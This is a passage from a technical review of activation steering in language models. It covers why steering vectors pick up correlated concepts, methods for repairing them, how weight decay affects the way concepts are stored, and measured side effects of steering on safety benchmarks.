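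Their results also show that balancing has limits. The researchers randomized whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, so the label should have cancelled out of the vector. Yet steering often worked better for one label than the other, and the favoured label varied by dataset. The derivation above assumes that a concept adds the same vector to every text. If "agreeable, answer A" and "agreeable, answer B" shift the activations differently, a balanced set yields an average that may match neither shift. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

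Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vector, using 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model. Each vector was the average of 250 differences, one per question, between the activations with the desired answer and those with the other answer. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Differences in conflicting directions cancel when averaged, so a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had equal length, their average cosine similarity with the vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

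Separation along the steering vector was also a significant predictor of steerability. The activations for the two kinds of answer formed distinct clusters along the vector in steerable datasets but overlapped in unsteerable ones. Linear classifiers could separate the activations even in the unsteerable datasets, but this is weak evidence that the difference of means missed a better direction. Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate that many points into almost any two groups.

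More examples wouldn't have helped much, because vectors from 150 examples already had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500 in most datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for eliciting a behaviour, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors differed widely, with pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but no type of prompt was clearly best. Across all seven, steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

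This result partly supports the view that construction matters. If two vectors contain the same target component and are otherwise unrelated, a cosine of 0.07 between them means that 93% of each vector's squared length has nothing to do with the target. Vectors that steer the target equally well could therefore have quite different side effects, though Braun and colleagues didn't measure any. But a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with all of them. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the behaviour, which better prompts can't change.

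*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026) extends the analysis to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the positive and negative sets. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. It was still 0.74 after the researchers removed the average effect of each dataset. What remains after that step is variation between models and layers, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

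The same paper investigates why the ratio works, using artificial activations whose true concept directions are known. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, and of about zero with the largest overlap between concepts. This seems to favour estimation over storage as the explanation, but the simulation draws the other concepts at random, with no link to the target. Their contributions tend to cancel in the average, unlike that of a correlate such as Christmas, so overlap has little chance to affect the result.

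A contaminated vector can have a higher ratio than a clean one. In the December example, suppose everything other than the two concepts adds a total variance of 1. The balanced set, with Christmas in half the texts on each side, then has a ratio of $1/1.5 = 0.67$. The unbalanced set's ratio is about twice that, $1.64/1.18 = 1.39$, because Christmas lengthens the vector and varies less within each side. The predictors in these studies indicate whether a vector will move its target, so a researcher who chose datasets by them alone might end up with more side effects.

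### Measuring one concept at a time

Linear probes can pick up correlates in the same way, so a probe for Christmas may score well just by detecting December. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for auditing correlated concepts jointly. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the others and the outcome the network predicts. It finds combinations of concepts that account for the activations, then divides the explained variance among the concepts. Where several concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the strongest contributor. It also reports how much variance the concepts leave unexplained.

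One test of ICON used 90 image classifiers trained on synthetic pictures. Some of the candidate concepts had no influence on the network but correlated with concepts that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the estimated importance of these irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON.

A test on skin-cancer images isolates the effect of the auditing data. Rane and colleagues trained a classifier on images without a microscope lens at the edge, then audited it on images in which this artifact correlated with melanoma, at strengths from 0.30 to 0.94. At every strength, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The probe's estimate rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%, although the network was the same each time.

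Some apparent entanglement in language models may have the same origin. But ICON's rule for shared variance is a choice, and it can also hide real entanglement. If a network has merged December and Christmas, the rule may assign nearly all of their shared variance to one of them. ICON also measures how much of a layer's variance a concept accounts for, which doesn't determine what steering towards that concept will do.

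### Repairing a vector after training

If contamination is the problem, researchers should be able to reduce side effects without changing the model. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together in CelebA because both are more common in pictures of men, and the researchers found that their concept vectors pointed in similar directions. They attribute this to entangled representations in the network. But they estimated each vector by a regression that, for a yes-or-no attribute, gives a multiple of the difference of means, so the similarity could have come partly or wholly from the photographs.

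Their repair adjusts all the vectors together to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$$

The first term measures how well each vector fits its own concept. The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, so the second term penalizes every nonzero cosine between them. In the December example, this approach can recover the stored directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, because they are perpendicular. They are the perpendicular pair closest to $w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$ and $w_2 + 0.8\,w_1$ after each is scaled to length 1. If the stored directions overlap by 0.3, the perpendicular pair matches neither concept exactly, and steering along the new December vector still raises the Christmas reading by 0.15.

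To check whether the vectors got worse, Erogullari and colleagues measured how well each one ranked images with an attribute above images without it. For $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and the average ranking improved slightly. Much larger values produced perpendicular vectors that no longer matched their concepts. Even when the average improved, some vectors got worse. In one network, the vector for "pale skin" improved but the one for "young" got worse.

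In an image generator, the original necktie vector also added moustaches and glasses to faces, while the repaired one added a necktie with much less of either. This evidence is a few example pictures, with no measurement of how strongly each vector added the necktie.

In a second test, the researchers stamped a date on 40% of the training images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier learned to rely on the stamp. They also drew a white box on 50% of the stamped images and 10% of the rest, which by the earlier derivation adds 0.4 times the box direction to the stamp vector. Subtracting the original vector from the activations made the classifier slightly more accurate on stamped images but much less accurate on clean ones. With the repaired vector, it did well on both. Blond hair was strongly correlated with the stamp, so subtracting the original vector probably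 removed some of the information the classifier needed.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split steering vectors into parts. They built the vectors from biomedical and general-purpose answers in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They matched each activation from the biomedical set with the most similar one from the general set and took the difference. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 directions on these differences, and used language models to label the directions and discard unclear or redundant ones. Two to four directions remained in each case, for topics such as cell signalling, medical treatment and disease.

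To test consistency, they steered the answers to 128 unrelated instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering had added. The names had an average similarity of 0.14 to 0.21 when steering used the difference of means, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 when it used the separate directions. The original vector was therefore a mixture, as the contamination account predicts. In a second dataset, of safe and unsafe answers, the mixture included components that worked against the vector's intended effect.

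This repair makes the vectors narrower, so a cell-signalling vector no longer steers towards medicine in general. Hiramatsu and colleagues report that their directions don't cover all the biomedical concepts in the data, and they didn't compare how strongly the original and separated vectors moved the same target. The method also needs thousands of examples and many calls to a language model, and a different training run can give a different split. Singular value decomposition, a much simpler method, produced similar consistency scores but different concepts.

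Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a formula that depends on the text. Their aim is to turn one concept, the source, into another, the target, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a single pair of concepts, their solution amounts to

$$f(h) = h + \beta\,(m_t - m_s)\,\rho_s(h), \qquad \rho_s(h) = \frac{m_s^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar h)}{m_s^\top \Sigma^{-1} m_s}$$

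Here $m_s$ and $m_t$ are the covariances of the activations with the source and the target, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $\bar h$ is their mean, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The formula shifts the activations in proportion to how much of the source is present.

Reading December along the contaminated vector $w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$ would misclassify a July text about Christmas as a December text. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for the correlation and, if nothing else varies along the two directions, gives a reading of only December. The shift can still be contaminated. Using the formula to erase December, with covariances from random texts, subtracts $w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$ in proportion to December, which also changes Christmas. Complete linear erasure requires changing Christmas, since a probe could otherwise predict December from it.

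The researchers turned horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL and scored how well the pictures matched each word. On prompts for horses, the repair raised the motorcycle score from 49.1 to 68.7. A standard method, which reverses the component along the difference of means, raised it to 69.5, so the repair's gain was about 4% smaller. The repair changed pictures of cows a little over half as much as the standard method did, but changed pictures of legislators slightly more. Unlike the standard method, it did not turn motorcycles into horses.

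The repair did not weaken the target effect when Gaintseva and colleagues steered a Llama 2 chat model from toxicity to helpfulness. At the highest strength in their main comparison, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.371 to 0.281 with the repair, while its helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. With the standard method, toxicity rose slightly to 0.380 and helpfulness fell to 0.029. Scores for unrelated qualities, such as creativity and politeness, fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10 with the standard method but held steady with the repair. So a better-constructed intervention can sometimes both improve the target effect and reduce side effects. However, these unrelated qualities are an easier test than close correlates of toxicity would be, and measuring side effects across many behaviours is a separate task.

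### What a repaired vector cannot separate

All these repairs require the activations to differ between a concept and its correlate. If the network has merged December and Christmas on a single direction $w$, the activations contain only $(z_1 + z_2)\,w$. The unbalanced contrast set then gives $1.8\,w$ and the balanced one gives $w$. These vectors differ only in length, so they have the same side effects once the researcher scales them to the same strength.

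The other methods fail for the same reason. Both estimated concept vectors lie along $w$, so forcing them apart creates directions unrelated to either concept. A sparse autoencoder trained on the activation differences has no separate December and Christmas components to find. In Gaintseva and colleagues' formula, the source and target covariances are parallel, so the intervention can only stretch or shrink the activations along $w$. Their theorem also requires the source concept to have some linear trace in the activations. Liu and colleagues' small networks dropped concepts altogether under strong weight decay, and a dropped concept does not meet this condition.

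Until the concepts fully merge, a vector can steer toward December while avoiding Christmas, but its effect weakens as their stored overlap grows. If the overlap is $c$ and the network reads along the concept directions, such a vector of length 1 keeps $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its effect on December. Making up the loss takes 5% more steering strength at an overlap of 0.3, but 2.3 times the strength at 0.9. Stronger steering magnifies errors, as the long readouts described earlier do, so a correction that works in theory may fail in practice well before the concepts fully merge.

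Even if side effects come mostly from contaminated vectors, regularization still matters because it helps determine which concepts better contrast texts can separate from their correlates. Prieto and colleagues' narrow autoencoder merged some rare words with their correlates, and no choice of contrast texts could produce a separate vector for one of those words. Researchers would have to change the network itself, perhaps by adding a training penalty that favours separation.

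## What happened when researchers varied the regularizer

The most direct way to test the three views is to train the same network several times, change only the regularizer, and compare the results. Researchers have done this with language models and image classifiers, but they mostly didn't measure the overlap between a concept and its correlate, so their results need some interpretation.

### Language models pretrained with more decay

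Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters at several strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 10 in the smaller Llama models. They ran film reviews and news articles through each model and trained linear probes on the last-token activations to classify the reviews as positive or negative and the articles into four topics. Models with more decay generally had higher probe accuracy at every layer, in both families and at every size.

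This counts against the simplest version of the merging view, that strong decay blurs concepts in general. It is much weaker evidence about whether correlates merge, because a probe can do well on a concept that has fully merged with another. Suppose again that December and Christmas each appear in half of all texts, with a correlation of 0.8, and that the network stores only their sum. A probe that detects December whenever the sum is above zero is right about the 45% of texts that mention both, the 45% that mention neither and the 5% that mention only December. It is wrong only about the 5% that mention only Christmas, so its accuracy is 95%.

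Sentiment and topic are also broad concepts that affect most of the words in a text. In the two-concept autoencoder, a penalty removes the weakest modes first and leaves the strong ones nearly intact. So probe accuracy for sentiment could rise even if the network lost finer distinctions, which the probes didn't test.

Han and colleagues also measured rank in the attention heads with Kobayashi and colleagues' measure. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, which selects the tokens a head draws on. The value-output product, which carries what the head copies, stayed close to full rank. In the Llama models, the rank of the value-output product barely changed up to a decay of 1.0 and collapsed beyond that, at about the point where performance dropped sharply.

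At the default decay of 0.1, both products were nearly full rank. Kobayashi and colleagues had found a noticeable drop at the same setting in smaller models. One possible reason for the difference is that the setting means little without the learning rate and the length of training. Decay multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$ at every step, so if nothing else changed a weight, the share of it left at the end would be

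$$\prod_t (1 - \eta_t \lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

The shorter OLMo-2 runs had about 14,300 steps at an average learning rate of about 0.00022, so the learning rates add up to about 3.1. Over a run of that length, a decay of 0.1 alone would shrink a weight to 73% of its starting value, and a decay of 1.0 would shrink it to 4%. Under plain gradient descent, the imbalance between two factors shrinks by the square of these fractions, so it would fall to 53% of its starting value with a decay of 0.1 and to 0.2% with a decay of 1.0. Decay acts as a nuclear-norm penalty only once the factors are nearly balanced, so the runs with a decay of 0.1 may have ended too early for it to have much effect on rank.

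Longer training should then lower the rank, but the evidence is mixed. In OLMo-2 runs with seven times as much data, a weight decay of 0.1 gave lower rank. However, the finished OLMo-2 model, which was trained for much longer, is nearly full rank. Han and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule explains the difference, because they held the learning rate constant for most of training in their longer runs, while it fell gradually in the training of the other models.

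Which product loses rank matters for steering. The value-output product writes to the vector that researchers steer, so if it loses a direction, the head can no longer pass that direction on to later layers. The query-key product, which is the one that loses rank, only reads from that vector. If it loses the direction that distinguishes December from Christmas, the head responds to both in the same way, and steering towards December changes its attention much as steering towards Christmas would. Decay could therefore cause a side effect by making the head read two concepts as the same, even if the network still stores them separately.

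*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a similar compression in networks that learn several tasks at once. With weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0, the solutions for three tasks typically needed about four to six principal components, and those for two tasks needed five to eight. With less decay, they needed more. But these components are directions in weight space, and a network that needs few of them can still represent two concepts along different activation directions.

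### Why the unembedding matrix gains rank

Other experiments seem to show the opposite effect. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. In 18 of them, they compared weight decay strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 across six model sizes. They looked mainly at the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the token vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens.

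More decay raised the effective rank of this matrix and lowered the average cosine between its rows. It also raised the matrix's isotropy, a measure of how evenly the rows spread over the available directions. The average cosine between final-layer activations barely changed, although their effective rank rose under strong decay.

Decay lowers the rank of the matrix product in an attention head but raises the rank of the unembedding matrix, because it penalizes them differently. In an attention head, decay shrinks two matrices that the network multiplies together, which amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. The unembedding matrix multiplies activations. Decay doesn't penalize activations, and in these models a normalization step fixes their scale, so the penalty is the sum of the unembedding matrix's squared singular values.

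A squared penalty shrinks the largest singular values most, which makes the values more even and raises the effective rank. The nuclear norm instead reduces the smallest ones to zero.

Kulkarni and colleagues give a compatible explanation in which frequent tokens dominate the gradients during training and push many rows in similar directions, while weight decay limits how far this goes. They also cite earlier work attributing much of the crowding to the AdamW optimizer.

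Their decay settings are stronger than they look. The 75-million-parameter model trained for about 122,000 steps at a much higher learning rate than Han and colleagues used in their shorter OLMo-2 runs. Its learning rates summed over all steps come to about 330, roughly a hundred times the OLMo-2 total. By the formula above, a decay of 0.01 in this model shrinks an otherwise unchanged weight about as much as a decay of 1.0 does in the OLMo-2 runs. The experiments therefore compare strong decay with even stronger decay and include no run without decay.

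It would be tempting to take the lower average cosine as evidence that decay separates concepts, but an average cosine depends on only one property of the vectors. Scale all $n$ rows to length 1 and let $m$ be their mean. The sum of all their dot products, including each row's product with itself, is $n^2\|m\|^2$. Removing the $n$ self-products and dividing by the number of remaining pairs gives

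$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{n\|m\|^2 - 1}{n - 1} \approx \|m\|^2$$

The average cosine measures how strongly the rows share a common direction. Kulkarni and colleagues report values between 0.56 and 0.91 in several comparisons, so the shared component is large. This component doesn't affect predictions, because it changes every token's score by the same amount. Weight decay can therefore shrink it without reducing accuracy.

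For two particular tokens, the part of the overlap that affects predictions can even grow while the kinds of measures that papers report fall. Suppose the average cosine is 0.66 and the cosine between "December" and "Christmas" is 0.80. If every row has the same share of the common direction, removing that direction leaves a cosine of $(0.80 - 0.66)/(1 - 0.66) = 0.41$ between the two rows. Now suppose more decay lowers the average cosine to 0.30 and raises this remaining cosine to 0.60. The full cosine between the two tokens is then $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.72$. The average cosine and the full cosine have both fallen, but the remaining cosine has grown by almost half.

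The average also covers about 1.3 billion pairs of tokens, nearly all of them unrelated. The cosines between final-layer activations have a similar problem because they compare whole texts rather than concepts. The results fit the separation view's claim that decay reduces overlap among unrelated concepts, but they don't show how it affects overlap between correlated concepts such as December and Christmas.

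### Classifiers with a known correlate

Research on image classifiers addresses the question more directly, because it starts from a particular concept and correlate. A standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95% of the training images show the bird on its matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

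Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. A low value shows that the network relies on the background. This could be because it stores the two concepts together or because its last layer gives the background too much weight.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated these explanations by retraining only the last layer, on new images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69% to 91% on Waterbirds, and from 44% to 89% on CelebA, where the network predicts blond hair and the correlate is gender. If bird type and background had merged, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water would have had the same activations. No last layer could have told them apart, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds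 could not have exceeded 50%.

A retrained last layer could also classify the background in Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. Full neural collapse would have erased the background, since it makes the network represent all images of a class alike. So these networks stored both concepts in a form that a linear readout could separate, even though the two had a correlation of 0.87 in the training data. Much of this separation came from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88% with a new last layer.

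Weight decay mainly affected the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 0.01. On CelebA, the network trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best setting, but it had the highest after they retrained the last layer. Among their four image datasets, only a set of satellite photographs seemed to need some decay to learn good features.

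Their text experiment extended to much stronger weight decay. They further trained BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. Words like "never" are more common in contradictions, so negation is the correlate. The table shows worst-group accuracy after they retrained the last layer to predict either the relation between the sentences or the presence of negation. The last column applies the formula above to their training settings.

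| Weight decay | Relation | Negation | Share of a pretrained weight left by decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | 83.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 90.1% | 72% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 94.4% | 38% |
| 10 | 39.9% | 66.0% | 4% |

When decay strength increased from 0 to 3, the correlate (negation) became easier to read and the concept (the relation between sentences) became harder to read. The low-rank theory predicts a similar pattern if negation is a strong mode and the relation between sentences is a weak one.

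But a decay of 3 also removes more than half of each pretrained weight unless training restores it. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT from random weights, the accuracies were 45.4% for the relation and 94.9% for negation. Strong decay may therefore have made the model more like one without pretraining, so the loss of the harder concept may be unrelated to its correlate. The result is still a warning that decay can preserve a simple correlate while the model loses a more complex concept.

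### A coloured border

In 2026, Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, proposed that decay makes networks abandon such shortcuts over time. They assume that a network which relies on a correlate needs larger weights than one which uses the intended concept. Decay then slowly moves the network from the first solution to the second. If the squared weights have to shrink from $V_{\text{sc}}$ to $V_{\text{st}}$, the time required is proportional to

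$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

With weak decay, the network doesn't finish the change during training, and with very strong decay it can't learn either solution. Intermediate decay should work best.

To test this, the researchers added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own colour, which appeared on 95% of its training images. They trained a small network at seven decay strengths and tested it on images without borders. They list accuracy on these clean images as 58 to 69% at decay strengths of 0.001 to 0.01, 55 to 58% at 0.05 to 0.3, and 26 to 44% at 0.5 to 1.0. On these figures, the network did best with weak decay, although the researchers write in their summary that accuracy peaked near 58% at intermediate decay.

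A larger network, ResNet-18, did show a peak. Without normalization layers, its clean accuracy was 60% at a decay of 0.01, 70% at 0.1 and 50% at 1.0. With the usual batch normalization, it was 74%, 78% and 75%. The theory's formula for the delay failed even on the coloured borders. The paper is also inconsistent about its main assumption, because in one passage the shortcut has the smaller weights.

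Changing the data had a larger and more regular effect. At a decay of 0.1, the small network's clean accuracy fell from 78% when the border matched the class half the time to 75% at a match rate of 0.8 and 58% at 0.95. When the border always matched, accuracy was 10%, which is chance for ten classes. We can't expect any decay strength to fix that last case, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the class from its border. These results fit the third view, that the data matter most.

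The type of normalization mattered too. Two versions of ResNet-18, one with batch normalization and one with group normalization, lost almost the same share of their squared weights after the peak (66% and 67%), but their clean accuracies were 78% and 51%. Smaller weights alone therefore don't determine how much a network relies on a correlate.

Stronger decay gave no benefit on more natural images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 7% and 9% at all six strengths, from 0.0001 to 1.0. These networks had no pretraining, which probably explains why they did much worse than those of Izmailov and colleagues. On CelebA, with smiling as the concept and blond hair as the correlate, worst-group accuracy fell slightly from 89% to 87% as decay rose from 0.001 to 1.0.

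Truong and Truong didn't retrain the last layer, so their accuracies show how much the networks used the border, not how they stored it. At a decay of 0.1, the last layer's squared weights fell by 45% from their peak, compared with 31% in the first layer, which suggests that the last layer was again the most affected.

### Penalties on the activations

Weight decay affects activations only indirectly. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, instead penalized the activations themselves. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of last-layer activations for a batch of examples, they minimized

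$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_1\|\Phi\|_* + \lambda_2\|\Phi\|_F^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss. The nuclear-norm term favours activations that vary along few directions. The Frobenius term penalizes squared size, and Wen and colleagues added it because they found that the nuclear norm alone could drop useful features that are highly correlated with others. In an example picture of a waterbird, a network with only the nuclear-norm penalty focused on the head and largely ignored the wing. With both penalties, it used both.

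They support this with a proof for a simpler problem, linear regression on two features with correlation $\rho$. There the counterpart of the nuclear norm is a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. Let the coefficients without any penalty be $a$ for the weaker feature and $b$ for the stronger one. The regression drops the weaker feature once $\lambda_1$ reaches $(1+\rho)\,a$. Adding the squared penalty raises this threshold to

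$$\frac{(1 + \lambda_2 - \rho^2)\,a + \lambda_2\,\rho\, b}{1 + \lambda_2 - \rho}$$

For example, let $\rho = 0.8$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$. Without the squared penalty, the weaker feature disappears at $\lambda_1 = 0.54$. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, it remains until $\lambda_1 = 0.77$. The squared penalty favours spreading the weight over both features, and the effect is larger when they are more correlated. This is useful when both features belong to the bird, such as its head and wing, but the same mathematics applies when one of them is the background. In a simulation, adding the squared penalty also made the model keep more of the misleading features.

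The table shows worst-group accuracy with ordinary training on three datasets. In the third, CivilComments, a network classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the correlate is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

| Penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Frobenius only | 78.0% | 43.9% | 58.9% |
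| Nuclear norm only | 78.8% | 44.1% | 59.3% |
| Both | 79.8% | 52.6% | 60.5% |
| Weight decay on the last layer | 78.9% | 44.8% | not tested |

On Waterbirds, all four kinds of regularization gave nearly the same result, so the gain can't come from anything specific to low rank. Part of it may not come from regularization, since Wen and colleagues took the no-penalty figures from earlier papers. Average accuracy was also lower, at about 89% with the penalties and 97% without. Combining penalties helped most clearly on CelebA, where neither helped alone but the two together added almost eight points. That gain rests on only three training runs per setting.

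The penalties helped less when combined with methods that already correct for rare groups. For example, giving more weight to rare groups reached 88.0% on Waterbirds without the penalties and 89.1% with them. Reweighting the groups thus did more than either penalty, which again favours the view that data matter most.

These results show that a moderate nuclear-norm penalty need not make a network confuse a concept with its correlate, but not that the network stores the two separately. A network that discarded the background would also have high worst-group accuracy, and nobody could then steer its last layer towards a water background. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the background was still readable.

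### Whether ordinary decay is strong enough to merge concepts

In the two-concept autoencoder, concepts merge when the penalty $L$ reaches $1 - r$, the strength of the mode that distinguishes them. The experiments don't measure $L$ directly, but rank gives a rough indication of it, because a matrix would have lost rank if many of its modes had fallen below the threshold.

By this measure, a decay of 0.1 was too weak to merge much in the attention heads that Han and colleagues examined. A decay of 1.0 removed many weak modes from the query-key products, but few from the value-output products, which write to the activations that researchers steer. In classifiers, too, concepts with a strong correlate stayed readable at ordinary decay strengths, and the largest change was in how the last layer weighted them.

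A decay of 1.0 is a plausible setting, however. In Han and colleagues' shorter runs, prediction error was lowest with a decay between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. In the longer runs, 0.1 gave the lowest error, but models with more decay still learned new tasks better afterwards. If developers use more decay as a result, attention heads with much lower rank could become common.

Bottleneck width may matter more than weight decay at its default setting. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, each attention head works with 128 dimensions out of 2,048. Even a full-rank head discards everything outside those 128 dimensions, so it can fail to distinguish two concepts without any weight decay. Other heads may preserve the distinction.

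Rare concepts are the most likely exception. The strength of a distinguishing mode depends on how often the distinction comes up and how much it helps prediction. The difference between December and Christmas matters in many texts, but the difference between a rare astronomical term and its close neighbours may matter in only a few. A penalty far too weak to merge December with Christmas could still merge the rare term with its neighbours. The probes for sentiment and topic would not detect this, and losing a few such modes would hardly change the rank of a matrix. Rare words in the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues did merge with their correlates, but most clearly when the layer was very narrow.

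## Whether overlapping directions predict steering side effects

Weight decay at ordinary strengths probably leaves December and Christmas distinguishable, but their directions may still overlap. The overlap causes side effects only if later layers fail to correct for it. They can correct for any overlap unless the two directions have fully merged, but weight decay penalizes the weights they need to do so.

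### What it costs to ignore an overlap

In the earlier two-dimensional example, December lies along $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and Christmas along $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their overlap is 0.6, but a readout along $(0, 1.25)$ gives 1 for Christmas and 0 for December, so steering along $w_1$ doesn't change it. The overlap alone therefore doesn't establish whether steering will have side effects.

For a general overlap $c$, the Christmas direction is $(c, \sqrt{1-c^2})$. A readout that ignores December must have a first entry of zero, and to return 1 for Christmas its second entry must be $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Its length is therefore

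$$\|r\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

At $c = 1$ the concepts have merged, and no such readout exists.

Weight decay penalizes the squared length of the readout, so a network may settle for a shorter one that picks up some December. To see how much, keep the concept directions fixed and give both concepts a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Then choose the readouts that minimize the squared error plus $L$ times their squared length. As in the autoencoder, the problem splits into two modes. The shared mode has strength $(1+c)(1+\rho)$ and the difference mode has strength $(1-c)(1-\rho)$. The best readouts recover a share $q/(q+L)$ of a mode of strength $q$. For each unit that steering raises the December reading, the Christmas reading then rises by

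$$\frac{L\,(c+\rho)}{(1-c^2)(1-\rho^2) + L\,(1+c\rho)}$$

The table gives this side effect for a penalty of $L = 0.1$.

| Overlap $c$ | Length of a readout that ignores December | Side effect, uncorrelated concepts | Side effect, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
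| 1 (merged) | none exists | 1 | 1 |

Without a regularization penalty, the side effect is zero whenever the overlap is below 1. With a penalty, the side effect at an overlap of 0.6 can be 0.08 or 0.37, depending on how strongly the concepts correlate in the data. Even orthogonal directions have a side effect of 0.17 when the concepts correlate, because the network partly compensates for a shortened readout by using December as evidence for Christmas. Regularization can therefore increase side effects without changing the concept directions.

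### What steering changes in practice

The largest survey of side effects on safety tests comes from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested the results on 17 datasets. They summarized the side effects, which they call entanglement, as a root-mean-square change:

$$\text{side-effect score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

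Here $D$ is the set of datasets that don't test the steered behaviour, and $y_d$ is the model's result on dataset $d$ before steering. The score counts improvements as well as harm, and large changes dominate it. If steering changes the result on one of 16 datasets by 20 points and doesn't affect the others, the score is 5, the same as if all 16 had changed by 5 points.

Reasoning changed the least, with a score below 2% whatever the researchers steered. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, and in normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views. The highest scores in these two areas exceeded 10% in Llama and were around 5% in the other two models.

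Steering against demographic bias produced gains that were all below 20%, probably because the models already did well. It also changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated, in ways the researchers couldn't predict. Still, the gain on the target exceeded the side-effect score in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model. For steering against hallucination, this was true in only 2 of 15, and steering made hallucination worse in 4 of the others. Weakening a model's tendency to refuse requests had side effects in nearly every area.

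Two results suggest that stored concepts aren't the only cause of side effects. Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, using two methods that each raised its accuracy by about 50% over the baseline. One method averages differences between activations on multiple-choice answers, and the other takes the main direction along which contrasting activations vary. Llama contradicted the text in its prompt more often with the first method and less often with the second. Its concept directions were the same both times, so overlap between them can't explain why contradictions increased with one method and decreased with the other. The difference must come from the vectors and how the researchers applied them.

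When Siu and colleagues steered models away from contradicting the prompt, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's moved to the right. If both models had simply learned the same link between accuracy and politics from similar training text, we would expect their answers to shift in the same direction.

The choice of vector also affected the size of the side effects. By default, the researchers rejected vectors that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

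### Cosine similarity as a forecast

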